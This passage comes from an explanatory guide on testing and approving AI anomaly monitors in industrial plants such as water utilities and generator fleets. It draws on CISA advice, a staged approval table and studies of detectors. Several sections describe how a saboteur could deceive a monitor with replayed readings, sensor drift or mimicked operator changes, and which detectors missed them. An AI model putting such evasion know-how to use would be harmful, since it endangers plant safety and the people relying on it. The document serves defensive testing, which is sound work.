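CISA wants owners to demand a list of software components from vendors, along with a contract that describes every AI feature, sets rules for the vendor's use of plant data, and lets the owner switch AI features off. Vendors should also tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. These warnings would matter most after someone publishes a new way to deceive a model that many plants use.

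The agencies are unusually firm about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in a plant because they can invent plausible but false information. The agencies' wording is "AI such as LLMs", so it is unclear how far the advice extends to other learned models. Language models have improved a great deal since the agencies wrote this, but even a far more capable one can't distinguish a true level reading of 1.70 m from a false one if all its inputs are the same in both cases.

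CISA recommends testing first on infrastructure built for the purpose, then on realistic equipment outside production, and only then in the live plant. Operators and engineers should take part in critical decisions, and owners should set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional control. The agencies also recommend regular red-teaming, in which testers attack the system as an adversary would, but they give no number for how well a monitor must resist such attacks. The guidance's only performance figures are for downtime, maintenance costs, equipment effectiveness and network load in a fictional generator example.

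Owners have to set their own pass marks for now, though NIST may eventually provide them. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced in April that NIST would write a guide for critical infrastructure. The document, which is only a concept note, gives as one example a plant monitor "hardened against adversarial input".

### Six stages

The table puts this advice in order. CISA lists the people to involve but doesn't assign approvals, so the approvers in the table are suggestions. Whoever built or sold the monitor shouldn't approve any stage.

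| Stage | Evidence needed | Who approves | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the permitted use | A written list of what the monitor may and may not do, with a threat model | Plant manager | Nobody can say which existing checks will continue |
| Compare with a simpler method | Results for both on the plant's own data, with thresholds fixed beforehand | Process engineer | The simpler method does as well |
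| Test offline | Detection with true and false readings, on records the developers haven't seen | Process engineer and head of security | A saboteur could hide a disturbance that no other check would catch |
| Test with real controllers and a simulated plant | Time to the alarm, compared with time to the damage | Control and safety engineers | The alarm comes too late, or the monitor disturbs the controllers |
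| Run silently beside the live plant | Months of recorded alarms, each with an explanation | Operations manager | Staff couldn't check so many alarms, or can't explain them |
| Advise operators | Response times, and records of what operators did | Plant manager | Operators ignore the alarms, or stop checking the equipment themselves |

For the tank, the permitted use might be to alert the control room to a possible overflow or a false level reading. The detector would not be allowed to start or stop the pump, silence another alarm or replace the operator's daily look at the gauge. Owners often save money with a monitor by having staff do less, but a plant that gives up checks like this one can suffer more harm if someone deceives the monitor.

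### Whether something simpler would do

Two studies from 2026 disagree about simpler methods. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant and on a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium, adding the same kinds of disturbance to recorded data from both. He limited false alarms to 0.1% of normal readings, or about three a day for a detector that decides every 30 seconds.

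The table shows the share of disturbed readings that the best detector in each group flagged. The classical group consists of PCA and three other well-established methods, and the neural group consists of an autoencoder and an LSTM.

| Disturbance | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural | Real plant, classical | Real plant, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small set-point changes that resemble an operator's | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
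| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Control loop driven towards instability | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Related sensors shifted together | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Sensors made noisier | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Old readings replayed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The classical methods did much better on the real plant, but no detector in the table caught replayed readings, so being simple doesn't make a method hard to deceive. The comparison also favours the classical group because it takes the best of four classical detectors but only two neural ones. Blakely didn't tune the detectors for each plant or adapt his disturbances to them. Almost all the plant's records came from steady operation, and he expects learned models to do better in plants that often start up, shut down or change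 products.

*Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 deep-learning methods with four simpler ones on three datasets from a pilot distillation plant and found a small advantage for neural networks. The best deep method averaged an F1 of 0.624 across the datasets, and the best simple one averaged 0.562. The comparison favours the neural group, because the best of 26 methods is more likely to score well by luck than the best of four. The faults were also ordinary ones, such as clogging, rather than sabotage.

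An owner therefore can't settle the question from published results and has to run both kinds of method on the plant's own data. It also helps to check what each simple method measures. One of Blakely's classical detectors scores how fast readings change, and it gave a lower anomaly score to a sensor stuck at a fixed value than to a healthy one. That detector would probably miss the tank's level reading frozen at 1.70 m, which a mass balance detects in under four minutes.

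### Offline tests and real controllers

The offline test uses the deception methods and test report described for anomaly detectors, or their equivalents for fault diagnosis and failure prediction. Ghosh and colleagues consider such a test essential before deployment. The owner should keep the test records away from the vendor and write down the pass marks before anyone sees the results. A separate pass mark for each serious consequence is safer than a single mark for the average, because a detector could catch 19 harmless disturbances and miss the twentieth, which causes an overflow.

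Recorded data doesn't change in response to a false reading, so the next test connects real PLCs to a simulated plant. When testers freeze the level reading at 1.70 m, they can check whether the alarm comes within the 30 minutes before the simulated water reaches the rim. They should also crash the monitor and overload its network connection to confirm that the PLC's scan cycle stays the same. CISA notes that virtual controllers can speed up testing when physical effects don't matter.

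The detection rate from a simulated plant is less useful than the timing. In Blakely's study, detection of the flow oscillation fell from 1.00 on the simulator to 0.06 on the real plant. Hartung and colleagues found an average F1 of 0.859 on simulated data and 0.532 on data from their pilot plant, where sensor noise was 5 to 20 times as high. Faults in the pilot plant also developed gradually, and the control system partly compensated for them. In Blakely's study, the ranking of detectors carried over to the real plant somewhat better than the detection rates did, so a simulator can help an owner choose which detectors to try in the plant.

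### The silent run and the first advice

During a silent run, the monitor receives live data and records its alarms, but operators don't see them. An engineer looks for the cause of each alarm. The review needs a rule for when to alert operators, because an engineer who sees signs of a real overflow must warn the control room at once.

The run should cover every mode of operation. *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (2026) examined false alarms that many detectors shared at a nuclear site. Two coincided with scheduled reactor shutdowns, so a maintenance calendar would have explained them. Another came when river and tide conditions made clogging likely, and staff may have prevented the clogging by acting early. An alarm recorded as false may therefore have been correct.

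At one false alarm a week, a 90-day run at the tank would produce about 13, enough to sort by cause. If the vendor promises less than one a month, confirming this at 95% confidence would take 90 days without a false alarm. The owner learns much less about missed attacks from a run without alarms, because there may be no attacks during it. Engineers can stage a few harmless faults, but most of the evidence on missed attacks has to come from the earlier tests.

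When the monitor starts to advise operators, the alarm should name the readings that disagree, and the operator should check the gauge before acting. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the French electricity company EDF that looks for anomalies in daily production forecasts, not live sensor data. To spare experts' attention, it emails them only the highest-ranked anomalies, and the method is simple enough to run on ordinary processors. However, a daily email would be far too slow for a tank that is filling, and an attacker could push a real problem off a short list by creating several anomalies that rank higher.

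### A saboteur in the generator example

In a fictional example from CISA, a generator owner wants 30 days' warning, 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The owner also requires few false alarms and enough context for staff to act on each alarm. CISA lists only one risk, premature replacement. The owner can reduce it by inspecting a generator before replacing anything, but a saboteur who hides a real failure is a greater danger.

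Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company has ten generators, which together develop 15 serious faults a year. Technicians check each generator every 90 days with a handheld vibration meter, which can detect a fault during the last 60 days before failure. The checks therefore find two-thirds of the faults, or ten a year, and the other five end in unplanned failures. A planned repair stops a generator for 30 hours, and an unplanned failure stops it for 100. The monitor detects 80% of faults 30 days before failure and gives four false warnings a year, each leading to a ten-hour inspection.

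The table compares three arrangements. It assumes that the monitor is equally likely to miss any fault, whether or not a technician finds it. In the last two columns, a saboteur keeps the monitor silent all year.

| Arrangement | Unplanned failures | Downtime | Unplanned failures, monitor deceived | Downtime, monitor deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly checks only | 5 | 800 hours | 5 | 800 hours |
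| Monitor only | 3 | 700 hours | 15 | 1,500 hours |
| Both | 1 | 560 hours | 5 | 800 hours |

Using both the monitor and the checks cuts downtime by 30%, which meets the company's target. If a saboteur deceives the monitor, the company loses this benefit but is no worse off than before it bought the monitor. If the monitor replaces the checks, however, a saboteur could nearly double the downtime. Without sabotage, replacing the checks would reduce unplanned failures from five to three and save 40 technician visits a year, which would help with the 15% cut in maintenance costs.

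A whole year of deception is the worst case. In jet-engine tests by Arunkumar and colleagues, even a patient attacker hid the need for maintenance in only about a fifth of critical windows. But a saboteur may need to hide only one fault, and the table leaves out injuries and the months it can take to replace a wrecked generator. The safest rule for the company is to let the monitor bring an inspection forward but never postpone or cancel one.

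### A short assurance case

*LLMs as Judges* (2025) defines an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. Here the main claim is that the monitor may advise the maintenance team to inspect a generator early, provided the quarterly checks continue. The results in the table are invented, and the pass marks are illustrative. Another plant would need its own pass marks.

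| Claim | Evidence | Illustrative pass mark | Result | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor warns of most faults 30 days ahead | 30 faults from the last two years, kept out of training | 22 of 30 | 24: pass | The true share could be anywhere from 63% to 90% |
| It does better than a simple rule | The same 30 faults, with a fixed limit on vibration | 4 more faults than the rule, with no more false warnings | 5 more: pass | Five faults is a small difference |
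| False warnings are rare | Six-month silent run | At most 3 | 2: pass | The true rate could be as high as 13 a year |
| A saboteur can't easily hide a fault | The 24 detected faults, with false readings from an attacker who can alter SCADA data | At most 3 hidden | 9 hidden: fail | A more skilled attacker might hide more |
| The quarterly checks don't depend on the monitor | Meters with no network connection; last year's maintenance records | 38 of 40 checks done on time | 39: pass | Technicians may become careless once they trust the monitor |
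| The company can manage without the monitor | Two weeks with the monitor switched off, without notice | No necessary work missed | None missed: pass | The drill didn't include a wider network failure |

The monitor may go into limited service. For 12 months, the company may use its warnings to schedule early inspections. The company may not treat the absence of a warning as evidence that a generator is healthy, because the monitor failed the test for that use. The same evidence would have led to a rejection if the company had asked to replace the quarterly checks with the monitor.

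The deception test was useful even though the company approved the monitor, because its result is the reason for keeping the checks. Without the test, the company would have seen only good results and could easily have chosen the arrangement that leaves it most exposed.

The number of false warnings is also uncertain. At 13 a year, they would take up 130 hours and reduce the saving in downtime from 30% to about 19%, below the target. The company should count them during the first year and reconsider its approval if they become more frequent. It also shouldn't change a pass mark after seeing a result. Raising the limit on hidden faults from three to nine would make every row a pass without making the monitor harder to deceive.

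### Operation after approval

CISA advises owners to log the AI system's inputs and outputs, with the time of each, under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. It also suggests a statistical check on the outputs. For the generators, that check should cover a lack of warnings as well as unusual ones. The monitor is expected to give about 16 warnings a year, 12 true and four false. If warnings arrive at random, the chance of none in a given 12-week period is only about 2.5%, so a gap that long is a good reason to check the generators by hand.

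Fallback means continuing without the monitor, and the owner should decide in advance what triggers it. Triggers could include a lost data feed, a disagreement with an independent sensor or a failed test after retraining. The generators would again have only their quarterly checks. At the tank, the PLC and the float switch would keep working, and an operator would read the gauge more often. Any operator on shift should be allowed to switch the monitor off, since it controls nothing.

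Staff also need to practise manual operation, which CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* says should be tested routinely. Many plants would struggle to keep it up. In a SANS Institute survey reported by The IT Nerd (2026) in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, only 15% of respondents thought their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours.

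According to POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift*, CISA's CI Fortify initiative of May 2026 tells operators to plan for weeks to months of running cut off from outside networks, much longer than 48 hours. It also tells them to assume that attackers already have some access to the plant. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its partners published steps for isolating vital systems. A monitor that runs in a vendor's cloud would stop working during isolation. One that watches network traffic might raise many false alarms, because an isolated plant has unusual traffic. The owner could find both problems in advance by running a drill. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* also advises water utilities to keep a paper copy of their isolation plan.

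If staff suspect someone has deceived the monitor, they should first check the equipment's true state with a gauge or handheld meter and make the equipment safe. They should then stop retraining, save the model and its logs where an intruder can't reach them, and compare the recorded readings with independent ones. CISA wants incident response plans to cover both attacks on an AI system and its ordinary failures. Staff may not know at first which they are facing, so the first steps should be the same for both.

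### Changes that require a retest

Approval applies only to the monitor and plant that the owner tested. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of published studies, describes systems in which monitoring during operation detects changes in conditions and triggers the collection of new evidence and a new safety evaluation. The table applies this idea to a plant.

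| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retraining, a new threshold or a vendor update | Comparison with the frozen reference, replay of known attacks and the deception test |
| New sensor, pump or control program | Offline tests, tests with real controllers and a short silent run |
| New data route or remote connection | Threat model and deception test |
| New product or mode of operation | Offline tests and a silent run that covers it |
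| Newly published deception method | Deception test with that method |
| New permitted use, such as automatic shutdown | Every stage |

The need to retest a monitor after each retraining is one more reason not to retrain too often. If a deception test takes four days, weekly retraining would require 208 days of testing a year, while quarterly retraining would require 16. Automating the tests would reduce this time, but someone would still have to examine the results.

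Owners may also want an AI agent to act on the monitor's warnings, for example by issuing work orders, which is a new permitted use. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with CISA and four other agencies, advises using such agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It recommends increasing their autonomy in steps and requiring a person's approval for any high-impact action. Its intended readers include critical infrastructure operators, but it concerns agents in IT environments. A plant has reason to be at least as strict with an agent that can affect equipment.

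### Whether small utilities can afford this

A small utility may reasonably object that it can't do all this. Suppose the six stages take 40 working days and quarterly retests another 16. For a utility with three employees who each work 220 days a year, those 56 days are 8.5% of working time in the first year. The utility would also need machine-learning and security skills that its staff probably don't have.

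The time might also do more good elsewhere. Greig reports in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (2026) that the year's attacks reached hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. Many of the devices involved should never have been online. Disconnecting a controller from the internet takes far less than 56 days and protects the plant whether or not it has a monitor. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, wants more funding for operators with few resources, but a small utility can't plan on receiving it.

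If 50 utilities use the same product, a vendor or state laboratory could run the offline and controller tests once for all of them. Blakely's results suggest a limit to sharing tests, because detection rates from one plant didn't hold at the other. Each utility would still need its own thresholds, its own silent run, and a deception test based on the readings an intruder could alter there.

Skipping the tests and using the monitor only for advice is cheaper, and it can be acceptable if the utility keeps every existing check. As in the generator example, a deceived monitor would then leave the utility about as well protected as it was before. But staff may slowly come to rely on the monitor anyway. The amount of testing should therefore depend on which existing checks the utility plans to give up. A monitor that only adds an alarm needs little testing, while one that replaces daily visits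 to a pump house needs the full sequence of tests.

Many small utilities would do better with a simpler monitor. For the tank, three rules could check whether the level is within range, whether the water balance adds up, and how long the pump has been running. An operator can understand these rules, and an engineer can work out by hand what they would miss. Adding a second level sensor with its own cable covers the main weakness of the water balance check, and the sensor needs no retraining.

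Simple rules may miss a pump that wears out gradually, and they are harder to write for a process with dozens of related readings or frequent changes of product. A chemical plant with such a process may need a learned monitor, and it is more likely to have the staff to test one. A utility with one tank and a 40-minute cycle should first record what its rules miss over a year, and consider a learned monitor only if those misses matter.
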